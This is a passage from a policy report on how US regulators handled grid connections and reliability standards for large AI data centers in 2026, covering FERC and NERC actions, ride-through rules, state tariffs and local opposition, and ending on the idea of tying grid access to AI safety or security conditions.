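Several parties objected that the arrangement was a retail matter for state commissions. The National Law Review reports that FERC rejected this objection because the power plant's own connection to the grid is under federal jurisdiction. In a rehearing order on June 18, 2026, FERC kept most of its December decision and settled some of the rates and terms for the new services.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central plains, wrote the first full set of rules for large loads in general. FERC accepted them on January 14, 2026. They apply to new commercial or industrial loads of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kV, or 10 MW on lines at or below that voltage, and they bind the utility or supplier that takes transmission service for the customer. The 500 MW project would face up to three extra studies before connecting. Once running, it would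 have to:

- send its load data to the grid operator in real time and provide extra load forecasts;
- let the transmission operator disconnect it remotely;
- raise or lower its load by no more than 20 MW per minute, unless told otherwise;
- have a high-speed measuring device installed at the transmission customer's expense;
- follow guidelines on staying connected during disturbances.

Read literally, the ramp limit would make the site take 25 minutes to go from zero to full load, and it would forbid the power swings of an unsmoothed training run. None of these conditions concerns what the customer computes.

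SPP also created a fast track for power plants that are built to serve one large load and are within two substations of it. In June 2026 FERC approved another option, which lets a large load take interruptible service for up to seven years while its suppliers obtain generation or finish upgrades.

SPP's study deposits seem unlikely to discourage speculative requests at this scale, though FERC expected them to. The fee and deposits total at most $335,000, while the 500 MW site would cost $20 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt.

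### The orders of June 18, 2026

FERC answered the Energy Department with six orders rather than the national rule many in the industry expected. The orders went to PJM, SPP and the operators in California, New England, New York and the Midwest. In each, FERC says the operator's tariff appears unjust and unreasonable, in whole or in part, and directs the operator to defend it or explain how to fix it. According to the law firm Linklaters, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, chose this approach largely because it is quicker than a rulemaking. Wilson and Li add that orders to operators already under FERC's jurisdiction are harder for a state to challenge in court.

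The orders raise the department's 20 MW threshold to 50 MW, on lines above 69 kV. They give the operators a fairly detailed picture of what FERC wants:

- a study of each request within 60 to 90 days, with financial commitments that grow as a project advances;
- published upgrade costs, and a standard contract that obliges whoever takes service for a large load to make minimum payments toward them;
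- cheaper or faster service for customers that will limit their use of the grid;
- joint studies of a large load and the power plant meant to supply it.

SPP had less to change than the others because it had already done much of this. Commissioner David LaCerte warned, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty", that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

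The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load but contain only two of the five largest AI sites, New Carlisle and Prometheus, both in PJM. Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta are in areas without a regional operator, and Stargate Abilene is on the Texas grid, which is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. Texas has its own rules under a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6. On the same day as FERC's orders, the state's utility commission approved a process in which ERCOT studies eligible requests of 75 MW or more in batches and divides the available capacity among them.

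### What the operators proposed and what FERC rejected

The operators had until August 17 to answer, but FERC allowed them to ask for up to 90 more days. Most of them probably used the full extension, since their main proposals arrived on November 16, the first working day after it would have ended. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible service, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency. One year is far longer than the 60 to 90 days in FERC's order, although a joint study covers more. Utilities that propose new rates or terms normally give FERC 60 days' notice, which suggests that FERC will start issuing decisions in mid-January 2027.

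PJM had already sent FERC a separate plan on August 13 for the years in which it expects to be short of capacity. According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, the plan would let a large data center start operating before anyone had secured enough new capacity to cover its demand. When supplies ran short, the uncovered part of that demand would be cut before PJM called on its demand-response customers.

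PJM tried to respect the states' role. Under the plan, PJM would tell each local distribution utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would work out with the state which customers had to comply (PJM, 2026). The plan also included a registry of large loads, which PJM had argued for in July (PJM, 2026).

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. It found that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision leaves data center curtailment largely to the states.

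In March, FERC had denied a complaint seeking the more direct approach. PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that watches the market for abuses, had asked FERC to find that PJM may refuse service to large loads it cannot supply reliably. FERC held that the monitor had not shown that PJM would violate any requirement without this authority, since reliability standards require PJM to identify a shortfall but not to fix it.

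The filings in that case, which RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) summarizes, show that the parties do not divide neatly into industry and public:

- Consumer advocates from five states supported the monitor. They argued that if PJM cannot say no, its review of utilities' requests is little more than a rubber stamp.
- The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, asked FERC to dismiss the complaint, and several power companies protested that nobody had shown PJM to be failing its reliability standards.
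- Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM had no way to moderate load growth but opposed "rationing" connections. Shapiro wanted faster construction of power plants and incentives for flexible load.
- New Jersey's utility board said that states could not oversee these connections alone, because the costs and reliability effects cross state lines.
- Two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, opposed the complaint as too vague and as a threat to state jurisdiction.

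New Jersey's point is the hardest to answer after October. A state can regulate the clusters within its borders, but PJM shares generation among 13 states, so a state that makes its own data centers curtail also protects customers in the other 12, which may do nothing in return. Each state therefore has a reason not to require curtailment, particularly if it wants the investment. FERC's rulings may well be correct readings of the law, but they leave nobody with clear authority to refuse a cluster because the region as a whole lacks the electricity for it.

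### Minimum payments, collateral and exit fees

States have acted more firmly on cost, through large-load tariffs. These are retail terms that a state commission approves for customers above a certain size. They usually require the customer to pay for most of its reserved capacity even if that capacity goes unused, to post collateral, and to pay a fee if it leaves early.

AEP Ohio's is the best-known example. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved it in July 2025 for new data centers larger than 25 MW. For up to 12 years, including a build-up period of as long as four, such a customer pays for at least 85% of the capacity it has contracted for. It also has to prove that it can afford the commitment, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project or cannot meet its obligations. The minimum works like this:

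billed demand = the larger of actual demand and 0.85 × contracted capacity

The 500 MW project would pay for at least 425 MW every month. If it drew only 300 MW because its chips arrived late, it would pay for another 125 MW it did not use. At an illustrative charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, the minimum comes to $51 million a year, or $408 million over the eight years after the build-up period. A developer can apply to several utilities at little cost, but it would be reckless to sign several contracts with minimum payments this large.

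Before the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30,000 MW. Within months of its approval, the figure had fallen to about 13,000 MW. This is good evidence that many of the requests were not firm, but the projects may still have been real. A developer comparing sites would drop the one with the strictest terms first and could still build at another. AEP's 190 GW queue across all its states shows that the demand had not gone away.

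Data center companies objected that Ohio had singled out their industry, when a steel mill of the same size would impose the same costs on the network. Their objection is reasonable as far as the cost of wires is concerned. The commission justified a separate class by citing the speed and uncertainty of data center growth and the number of requests. Ohio's consumer advocate supported the utility's proposal.

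Retail tariffs can also leave wholesale customers unprotected. Public power utilities and cooperatives in the same zone buy transmission at wholesale, and a group of them told FERC that the states' tariffs may not require the extra revenue to reduce wholesale transmission charges. A town's utility could therefore still pay for lines built for a cluster that never opened, even if the cluster's owner had paid its exit fee. The standard contracts in FERC's June orders are meant to prevent this. Utilities and developers now often negotiate financial guarantees case by case. These guarantees can be large, covering expected costs over a first term that is often ten years, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). But FERC Commissioner Judy Chang doubts that privately negotiated guarantees protect other customers well enough.

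Even the contracts FERC wants would not change how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades among its customers. Ratepayer advocates from five states complained about this in July (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

Power plants raise the same question. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for an emergency purchase of new generating capacity. They wanted the cost to fall on suppliers of new data centers that had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to curtailment. In September FERC approved only part of PJM's version because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. In an October filing, the Energy Department urged PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks or disappears, so that it can charge the customers responsible. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections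 from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) calls the filing rare. Such tracking would also give officials a running record of which large sites are actually under construction.

### Local refusal

Local governments have the clearest power to refuse a cluster. Their authority comes from zoning and land-use law, so they don't have to show a grid shortage, and federal transmission orders don't affect that authority.

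On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC for the count and Bloomberg for the finding that only one town voted in favor of data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution.

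Nearly all of these votes went the same way, but the places that held them are not a representative sample of the country. Measures reach the ballot where opposition is already organized, and towns that welcome a data center have no reason to vote on restricting one. The measures also differed in what they restricted. A refusal can end a particular project, but it has much less effect on how much gets built overall, because the developer can try the next county. Refusals may even favor the largest companies, which can afford to pursue several sites at once.

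A state moratorium would be harder to avoid than a town's. In February 2026, New York legislators introduced a bill to pause permits for large new data centers for at least three years. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) also reports that James Talarico, the state's senator-elect, wants to end a data center sales tax exemption that may soon cost $3.3 billion. A pause in Texas would matter more than dozens of town votes because Stargate Abilene and much of the load now waiting to connect are there. But Hinojosa made the demand as a candidate, and any lasting measure would need the legislature's agreement.

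These campaigns are about bills, land, water and noise. A zoning board sees little difference between a cluster training a frontier model and a warehouse of ordinary web servers.

### Rationing by published criteria in Ireland and Singapore

Ireland and Singapore have small grids and many data centers, and in both countries national authorities decide openly how much more to allow.

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to judge each connection application by whether the site was in a congested part of the grid, whether it could supply its own power when needed, and whether it could reduce demand on request. New connections around Dublin practically stopped. In December 2025 the regulator replaced these criteria with a more definite rule. A new data center must provide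 generation or storage equal to the capacity it requests, on the site or nearby, and make it available to the wholesale market. After a six-year transition, it must also match 80% of its annual use with renewable power generated in Ireland.

For a 500 MW site, the first condition requires 500 MW of power plants or batteries. If the site uses 70% of its capacity on average, the second requires an average of 280 MW of renewable power, or about 930 MW of wind turbines producing a typical 30% of their rated output. Few developers could meet those terms quickly, but developers can read the terms before buying land, and those who meet them don't need an official's favor.

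Singapore instead makes developers compete for approval. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019, invited proposals for a trial round in 2022, and awarded about 80 MW to four applicants in 2023. To qualify, a site had to keep its total power use within 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, and the government also weighed each proposal's contribution to the economy. A second round opened in December 2025 for at least 200 MW, which is not enough for one 500 MW cluster. It has stricter efficiency requirements and requires green energy to supply at least half the power.

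Singapore's contest gives officials a reason to ask what a data center is for, which a utility in Ohio has no need to know. But officials have discretion, so a losing applicant may find it hard to tell whether a rival was more efficient or they just preferred it. An Irish applicant can check its own proposal against the rule. Singapore's method also depends on one government controlling land, power and economic policy on a single island. Ireland's condition on generation would be easier to copy. PJM's rejected plan resembled a mild form of it, since customers that brought no capacity of their own would have been subject to curtailment. After FERC's October ruling, putting such a condition on data centers throughout PJM would probably require new federal legislation or parallel action by 13 states.

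## What do reliability standards require of data centers?

National reliability standards do not yet require anything of data center owners. In November 2026, NERC sent FERC the first standards that would. These would mostly require owners to supply data, keep records of disturbances and follow grid operators' instructions. Regional grid operators, led by Texas, are the first to require data centers to stay connected through a voltage dip, the duty that matters most after the Virginia events.

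### How a standard becomes binding

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, splits the work between an industry-run body and a federal regulator. A standard passes through five stages:

1. A drafting team, mostly engineers from the industry, writes the text and answers public comments.
2. Companies that have joined the ballot pool vote. Approval takes two-thirds of the vote, weighted so that no one part of the industry can outvote the rest by numbers.
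3. NERC's board adopts the standard.
4. FERC approves it or sends it back.
5. NERC registers the companies that must comply, and NERC's regional bodies audit them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

FERC cannot write a standard itself. But FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that the agency can order NERC to submit one on a specific matter by a deadline. FERC can also enforce an approved standard without waiting for NERC. These powers check a process in which the companies that must obey a standard also vote on it.

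Section 215 covers a wider area than the connection orders of June 2026. It applies to users, owners and operators of the bulk power system throughout the contiguous United States, including Texas, where FERC lacks most of its other powers. That area includes all five of the largest AI sites.

### Why data centers were outside the system

A company has duties under a standard only if it belongs to a category in NERC's registry. The categories covered companies that generate power, own lines, or plan or operate the network. Data centers did not fit any of them, and in an April 2026 paper for its board, NERC (2026) described computational loads as "currently not registered". A utility could put technical conditions in its contract with a data center, but NERC could not audit the data center itself.

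This had seemed reasonable when large customers were mostly factories with motors, whose behavior utilities knew well. But it left a gap in the planning rules. Planners must normally design the network so that one ordinary fault, correctly cleared, does not cut off firm customers elsewhere, but customers who switch themselves off do not count toward that test. A utility can therefore be in full compliance even if a fault makes 3,800 MW of data centers switch to their own batteries.

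### From questions to an order

NERC began with alerts, which it can issue far more quickly than standards. A Level 2 alert in September 2025 recommended practices for connecting and operating large loads and asked utilities what they were doing. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) concluded from the answers that utilities and grid operators generally lacked sufficient processes to deal with the risks.

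That document is the Level 3 alert of May 4, 2026, the highest grade NERC has. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), called such alerts rare and reported that NERC's board had voted for this one on April 16. It asks utilities, planners and grid operators to take seven actions:

- collect detailed electrical models of each site, including the settings of its backup supplies;
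- study how much computational load an area can hold, and which faults could remove it;
- treat growth, new settings or a new use of the site as changes that call for fresh studies;
- test each site before it goes into service;
- prevent ordinary faults from cutting off computational load, and work with customers on ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance;
- install recorders that capture what the site does during a disturbance;
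- set up direct communication with the people who run the site.

Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer its 33 questions by August 3. They did not have to carry out the seven actions, and NERC cannot penalize them for declining. Nine of the questions went to everyone and the rest to particular groups, such as planners or owners of transmission lines. NERC asked how much work each action would take, whether the company already does it and, if not, in which year it will start. It did not ask for a list of data centers. NERC can learn from the answers how prepared the industry is, but not where the clusters are or how they behave.

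In March, NERC told FERC that it intended to file its first standards for computational loads by the end of the year. On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to file them by December 31, 2026, because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". Revised registration rules were expected on the same date, and NERC had to file a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) pointed out that the order put no duties on data centers themselves. Virginia's data centers dropped off the grid on July 22, six days after the order.

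The event gave NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, a strong argument for haste. In a letter of August 13, he urged the heads of power companies to make sure the proposals passed on the first ballot (quoted in Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). Companies had until September 3 to join the ballot pool, and the first vote ran from September 9 to 18. The standards had passed their final ballot by October 15 (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). NERC filed its proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026), though the drafting team had begun work only in May.

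### Who must register

NERC's proposal creates two new categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. They apply to sites with at least 50 MW of connected load, supplied through equipment connected at 100 kV or more. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the same thresholds for the version that passed the October ballot.

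NERC had started lower. Its April draft set the line at 20 MW and 60 kV, close to the level at which it had recently begun to register wind and solar plants. Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, a presentation by an engineer at the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, gives the figures behind the August change. NERC's data show 79,502 MW of data center load in service by the end of 2027, counting 37,675 MW still to be built:

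| Threshold | Load covered (MW) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 68,228 | 86% |
| 75 MW, the Texas definition of a large load | 63,960 | 80% |

The standards would impose no duties on the remaining 11,274 MW. The threshold hardly matters for frontier clusters, since the smallest of the five largest AI sites has a computing load more than twelve times the threshold. However, even a 50 MW site can run about 30,000 current AI chips.

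The 50 MW threshold matters more for the problem that prompted the rules, which was data centers disconnecting at the same time. In Virginia in 2024, the average connection lost only about 25 MW. NERC's definition counts all the connections at "a single location" together, so a campus cannot avoid registration by taking power through several substations. But several data centers with different owners along the same road could each stay below 50 MW and still disconnect together.

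### What owners would have to report

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), an ERCOT presentation, describes the three new standards as they stood in August. The final ballot and the filing came later, so some details may have changed.

| Standard | Main duties of the site's owner or operator |
|---|---|
| CLO-001, connection and modeling | Cooperate with studies; supply electrical models and show that they match the equipment as installed; update the data at least every 13 months |
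| CLO-002, operations | Supply the data that grid operators specify; keep a working line of communication; follow operating instructions |
| CLO-003, protection and recording | Record when circuit breakers open and close; have a process for setting protection equipment; where the owner also owns the main transformer, record faults and slower disturbances there |

The modeling data must include the settings that determine when the site disconnects and how it recovers, the share of its load that comes from computing equipment, and the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment. If an owner changes the site in a way the regional planner has defined as significant, it must update the data without waiting for the 13 months to end.

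The duty to follow instructions may prove the most important of these. A grid operator that expects a problem could tell a cluster to hold its load steady or reduce it, and the cluster's operator would violate a federal standard by refusing. At present, whether the cluster must comply depends on its operator's contract or on state law.

Brinckman expected FERC to approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027, and Meier advised companies to prepare for duties beginning that year. Both dates are estimates because FERC can still send the proposals back.

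None of the three standards sets a minimum ride-through. The recorders required by CLO-003 would have shown the disputed order of events in Virginia on July 22, but nothing in the package would have prevented the loss. According to Meier, NERC chose the measures that would help most and could be finished in 2026. It therefore adapted existing rules for power plants and lines and left out technical limits that are still changing or may need to differ between regions. The choice is defensible because a numerical limit needs evidence about what the equipment can do, and the new models and recorders will supply some of that evidence. But for at least another year, sites can keep their present settings without breaching a national standard.

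### How to read a ride-through curve

A ride-through rule says how long equipment must stay connected at each level of voltage. The deeper the dip, the shorter the time. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, gives these minimums:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
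| 0.90 to 1.10 | Unlimited |
| 0.80 to just under 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to just under 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |

Suppose a 500 MW cluster is running at full load when a fault pulls its voltage down to 0.60 per unit for a tenth of a second. The cluster has to stay on because the dip is shorter than the half-second limit at that voltage. It also has to keep drawing power from the grid, though it may reduce its draw in proportion to the voltage, to 300 MW. Once voltage rises above 0.90 per unit, the cluster has two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier load, or 450 MW.

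The allowance for reduced power exists because a site needs more current to maintain its power when voltage drops. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a site that kept drawing its full 500 MW at 0.60 per unit voltage would need 1 ÷ 0.60, or 1.67, times its normal current. That would pull the voltage down further and exceed the cap in PJM's draft, which limits current during a dip to 1.5 times the normal maximum. A site that holds its current constant draws 60% of its full power.

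A deeper dip, to 0.30 per unit for 0.06 seconds, would be much like those in Virginia in 2024. Below 0.50 per unit, the cluster may cut its draw as far as it needs to, even to zero, and run its servers on batteries. Below 0.35, its cooling equipment may also trip. If 100 MW of cooling trips, the target becomes 90% of the other 400 MW, or 360 MW, again within two seconds of recovery. A battery system that returns the load to the grid immediately can meet this requirement, but a diesel rotary system that relies on staff to switch the load back by hand cannot.

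Under PJM's rule, a site may disconnect during some faults. The 2022 fault in West Texas lasted 19 cycles, or 0.32 seconds, and a cluster whose voltage stayed below 0.50 throughout a fault of that length would be allowed to disconnect.

Controls that count voltage dips need a separate rule, because a site can ride through each dip individually and still disconnect on the third. PJM's draft forbids disconnecting on a count alone. Where equipment limits make such a control necessary, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would have covered the 2024 event. According to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), Dominion already asks certain large customers to withstand six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. AEP, another utility in PJM, asks for only two consecutive voltage excursions, so a site could disconnect on the third, as happened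 in Virginia, and still meet AEP's minimum.

PJM's draft also has a frequency curve, which is less demanding in practice. Sites must stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. That range includes 60.4 Hz, the level ERCOT wants to avoid, which is well above the July peak frequency in Virginia.

### Texas, PJM and the Midwest

Texas has gone furthest. Its utility commission approved ERCOT's rule on July 9, 2026, and the rule took effect on August 1, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). The rule's curve is similar to PJM's, with the same two seconds to recover and the same allowance for cooling equipment. ERCOT will not fully enforce the band between 0.50 and 0.80 per unit until after January 1, 2028.

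The rule does much less about existing sites. Its exemptions include sites that were operating or had approval to energize by November 14, 2025, and sites that had signed a connection agreement before that date. Stargate Abilene, whose first buildings were running by September 2025, is probably at least partly exempt. Texas will therefore have both exempt and covered clusters, and ERCOT will have to keep limiting how much of the older, more sensitive load operates in one area.

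A failure also doesn't bring an immediate penalty. Utility Dive, citing the firm Kenteel Engineering, reports that the owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause and another 90 to write a corrective plan, and must then carry out the plan. A site could stay vulnerable for half a year or more after its first failure. But an owner that expects help finding the fault has less reason to hide it than one that expects a fine.

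PJM's September draft is stricter on existing sites. It covers the same 50 MW and 100 kV sites as NERC's registration proposal. Sites already running or under way would have to comply by November 1, 2027, or within a year of opening, whichever is later. If a site contributes to instability or cascading loss of load, PJM could require compliance within 90 days. PJM is right to be strict with existing sites, because they include the ones that dropped 3,800 MW in July, which a rule for new sites would not cover. However, PJM said in the draft that it was exploring extensions to both deadlines, so the final terms could be less strict.

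The draft is part of PJM's answer to FERC, which asked in a June order whether PJM's tariff needed ride-through and ramp-rate requirements. Patel reports that PJM, like NERC, filed proposals in November. In September, PJM planned to settle a ramp-rate limit in early 2027. PJM would also apply its requirements through the company that takes transmission service for the data center, and that company would have to ensure that the data center complies. Individual utilities could set stricter terms but not weaker ones.

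MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, has drafted a curve that allows one second for recovery instead of two, according to Egan and Choi. A developer that builds in three regions could face three sets of limits, plus each utility's additions.

A national standard would set a minimum for all of them. NERC's working group on large loads has recommended ERCOT's voltage curve, with modifications, for the whole country, and separate frequency limits for each of the main grids. According to Meier, the proposal also covers how fast load must return after a fault, how much current a site may draw during one, and how quickly frequency must be changing before a site may disconnect. Drafting should run through 2027. The group still has to decide how to treat sites that are already operating or have signed agreements, the point on which Texas and PJM differ most.

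### What the companies object to

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told ERCOT in March 2026 that it did not support rapid implementation without "a much more substantiated, engineered solution". The coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) argue that there are several workable ways to handle voltage dips and ask for a joint engineering process before ERCOT picks one. The group also wanted cooling equipment treated separately, because motors behave differently from servers. ERCOT responded to these points later that month in its own *NOGRR Comments* (2026), and the approved rule lets cooling equipment trip in the deepest dips.

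Supporters of the industry complained more broadly about cost, saying that redesigning facilities would take years and billions of dollars, E&E News reported in *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. ERCOT's Billo replied that data centers and cryptocurrency mines were already tripping during normal faults.

The cost of compliance depends on which part of the rule a site fails. If a control switches the site to backup power after three voltage disturbances, the owner can change its settings, which would have kept most of the load lost in 2024 on the grid. Continuing to draw power at 0.60 per unit is harder, since many backup supplies switch to battery well before voltage falls that far, and some owners may have to replace equipment. ERCOT's 2028 date for that band gives them time. New sites can bear the cost more easily. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through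 rules that protect reliability*, wrote in November that the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to come online. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power equipment, and so benefits from strict rules. A few months of records from those sites would test the industry's claim better than either side's estimates.

Industrial customers and the Texas Blockchain Council also questioned whether ERCOT has legal authority to set reliability requirements for retail customers, and the power companies Vistra and Intersect joined the council in arguing that the rule was retroactive. ERCOT (2026) rejected both arguments in its *NOGRR Comments* of April 24. After the commission's vote, the Data Center Coalition said that the commission, not ERCOT, was best placed to act, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* raised the possibility of a lawsuit. The commission's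 approval weakens the objection to ERCOT's authority, but a court could still find that ERCOT had no power to propose the rule. Registration under section 215 would give NERC's rules a firmer legal basis, because that law expressly covers users of the bulk power system.

### The precedent of wind and solar plants

Regulators have faced a similar problem before with wind farms, solar plants and batteries. These connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current electronically. Like a data center's power supplies, inverters follow programmed settings and can disconnect in milliseconds. In August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused a series of line faults. One of them led solar plants to cut about 1,200 MW of output, even though the lines' protection had worked properly.

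NERC responded with alerts and guidelines, but they did not solve the problem. Solar plants near Odessa, Texas, lost more than 1,000 MW of output after a single fault in 2021 and again in 2022. FERC ordered mandatory standards in 2023 and approved a ride-through standard for inverters, PRC-029-1, in 2025, nine years after the fire.

A revised version of the standard passed its final ballot on August 7, 2026, and three days later NERC published a guide to using discretion in enforcing the original, according to Henry's *August 2026 NERC Update* (2026). Equipment limits are a main reason for the revision. Plant owners whose hardware cannot meet part of the curve would have to document the limit and agree on operating measures with the local transmission companies, as PJM's *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026) explains. NERC also had to widen its registry, because many wind and solar plants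 were too small for the old categories. Standards would start to apply to those plants on May 15, 2026, according to Mondaq's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*.

This history is strong evidence that advice alone does not work. It offers little evidence yet on whether binding rules work, because the one for inverters is too new to have a track record. It also suggests that the main dispute will be over exemptions for older equipment, as it already is in Texas.

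Voluntary measures should work even less well for data centers than for solar plants, because data center owners have less incentive to act. A solar plant that trips loses sales until it returns, so its owner has some reason to fix the settings. A data center that switches to battery power keeps working and loses nothing, and its owner may regard the transfer as the system working as intended. The timetable for standards has at least been quicker, with NERC filing its first standards for computational loads 28 months after the July 2024 event, although the part comparable to PRC-029-1 has yet to be written.

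### What officials would learn about a site

If FERC approves the proposals, they will create the first national register of the companies that own and operate large data centers. Regional planners and grid operators would also hold each site's location, size, electrical model and protection settings, along with recordings of its behavior during faults. Utilities and grid operators, rather than a government department, would hold most of this information, and confidentiality rules would cover much of it.

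In its May alert, NERC also asks planners to find out whether a facility is for ordinary computing and storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages if it does several. Converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility is one example it gives of a change that should trigger a new review. NERC wants this information because training and web hosting load the grid differently. However, the information comes from the owner, and planners can check it only as far as electrical behavior reveals the facility's use.

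The data described in the standards do not include models or customers. The register would name whoever owns and operates the buildings, which is often not the company whose AI runs there. At New Carlisle, it would name Amazon, although Anthropic uses the chips. At Abilene, Oracle could transfer the whole site from OpenAI to another developer and have no electrical change to report if the new tenant's training runs drew power in the same way.

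## Could grid access be made conditional on AI safety or security?

Grid regulators could probably use existing law to make data centers protect their power controls against hackers. But refusing power to a cluster because its AI models might be dangerous would take a new state law or an act of Congress, and an agency able to judge the models. The rules that FERC, NERC and Texas worked on in 2026 deal with a site's electrical behavior and barely address the AI models it runs.

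### The argument, step by step

The case for governing AI through grid access has five premises:

1. Frontier AI needs large grid connections.
2. A developer needs permission for a large connection.
3. Whoever gives the permission can attach conditions.
4. Someone can check whether the developer meets them.
5. Meeting them makes AI less dangerous.

Frontier AI currently needs a great deal of power. The five largest AI sites each have at least 636 MW of computing equipment. But a developer with enough gas turbines could generate that power without a grid connection, at some cost.

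Data centers need official approval, and officials can withhold it suddenly. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, recounts how Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to data center approvals in September 2026. His stated reasons were Texans' safety and quality of life, and had nothing to do with AI models. Texas lifted the halt after Abbott lost the November election.

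A condition on new connections would not apply to clusters that are already connected, though growth would narrow that gap. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site two years from now will have about eleven times the computing capacity of today's, and it will probably need a new or larger connection. But some of that growth will come from better chips, which an owner can install at an existing site without requesting more power.

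Grid connections already carry conditions, such as the remote disconnection and ramp limits that SPP imposes. These conditions all serve the supply of electricity, and the main legal question is whether the law allows conditions that serve other purposes.

Some conditions on grid access are easier to check than others. An engineer can test a remote disconnection switch in an afternoon. Finding out whether a site is training a frontier model requires access to the operator's records, because the utility's meter doesn't show it. Judging whether the model is safe is harder still, and specialists disagree about how to do it.

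The fifth premise has a timing problem. A utility approves a connection long before the cluster is finished, when many of the models that will run there don't exist yet. The developer can promise then to follow certain procedures, but nobody can inspect models that haven't been built. A condition about model safety would therefore have to continue for as long as the site takes power, and enforcing it would depend on a credible threat to cut power to a working cluster.

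### Faster connection in exchange for security

The narrowest proposal is in *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026), from IFP, a think tank that wants data centers built faster. It would offer large customers quicker connection if they accept both curtailment and strict cyber and physical security. Customers in the ordinary queue would face no such security terms until NERC wrote standards for everyone.

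In a later brief, IFP listed the minimum controls. They apply to the systems that affect how a site draws power, and would require an owner to:

- keep an inventory of those systems and of every route by which someone can communicate with them;
- separate them from both the office network and the AI computing network;
- restrict and log remote access, including access by equipment vendors;
- fix known software flaws, and control changes to protection settings, load management and backup generation;
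- tell the grid operator promptly about a cyber incident that could affect the site's load;
- guard the substation, relay panels and backup-power controls physically;
- have an outside party attest to all this before the site first takes power, and periodically afterward.

An auditor could check each of these without learning anything about the AI models, which makes this the easiest of the proposals to carry out.

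Data center owners would have a strong reason to accept security conditions in exchange for faster grid access. IFP cites a study by Camus Energy, which modeled six candidate sites in one PJM utility's territory. It found that a 500 MW data center that had a flexible connection and contributed its own generating capacity could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than by the traditional route. The data center would need on-site energy for only 40 to 70 hours a year. Six sites in one territory aren't enough to establish a national figure, and Camus sells grid software. But opening even one year sooner would be worth far more to most developers than better locks and network controls would cost.

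The offer works only where data centers can get a faster grid connection. SPP has a process for this, but FERC rejected PJM's proposed interim service in October. A condition that covers only volunteers would also leave much of the risk in place, because a hijacked data center would do the same harm however it had connected to the grid. IFP relies on NERC to address the remaining risk later.

### Why attackers might want a data center's controls

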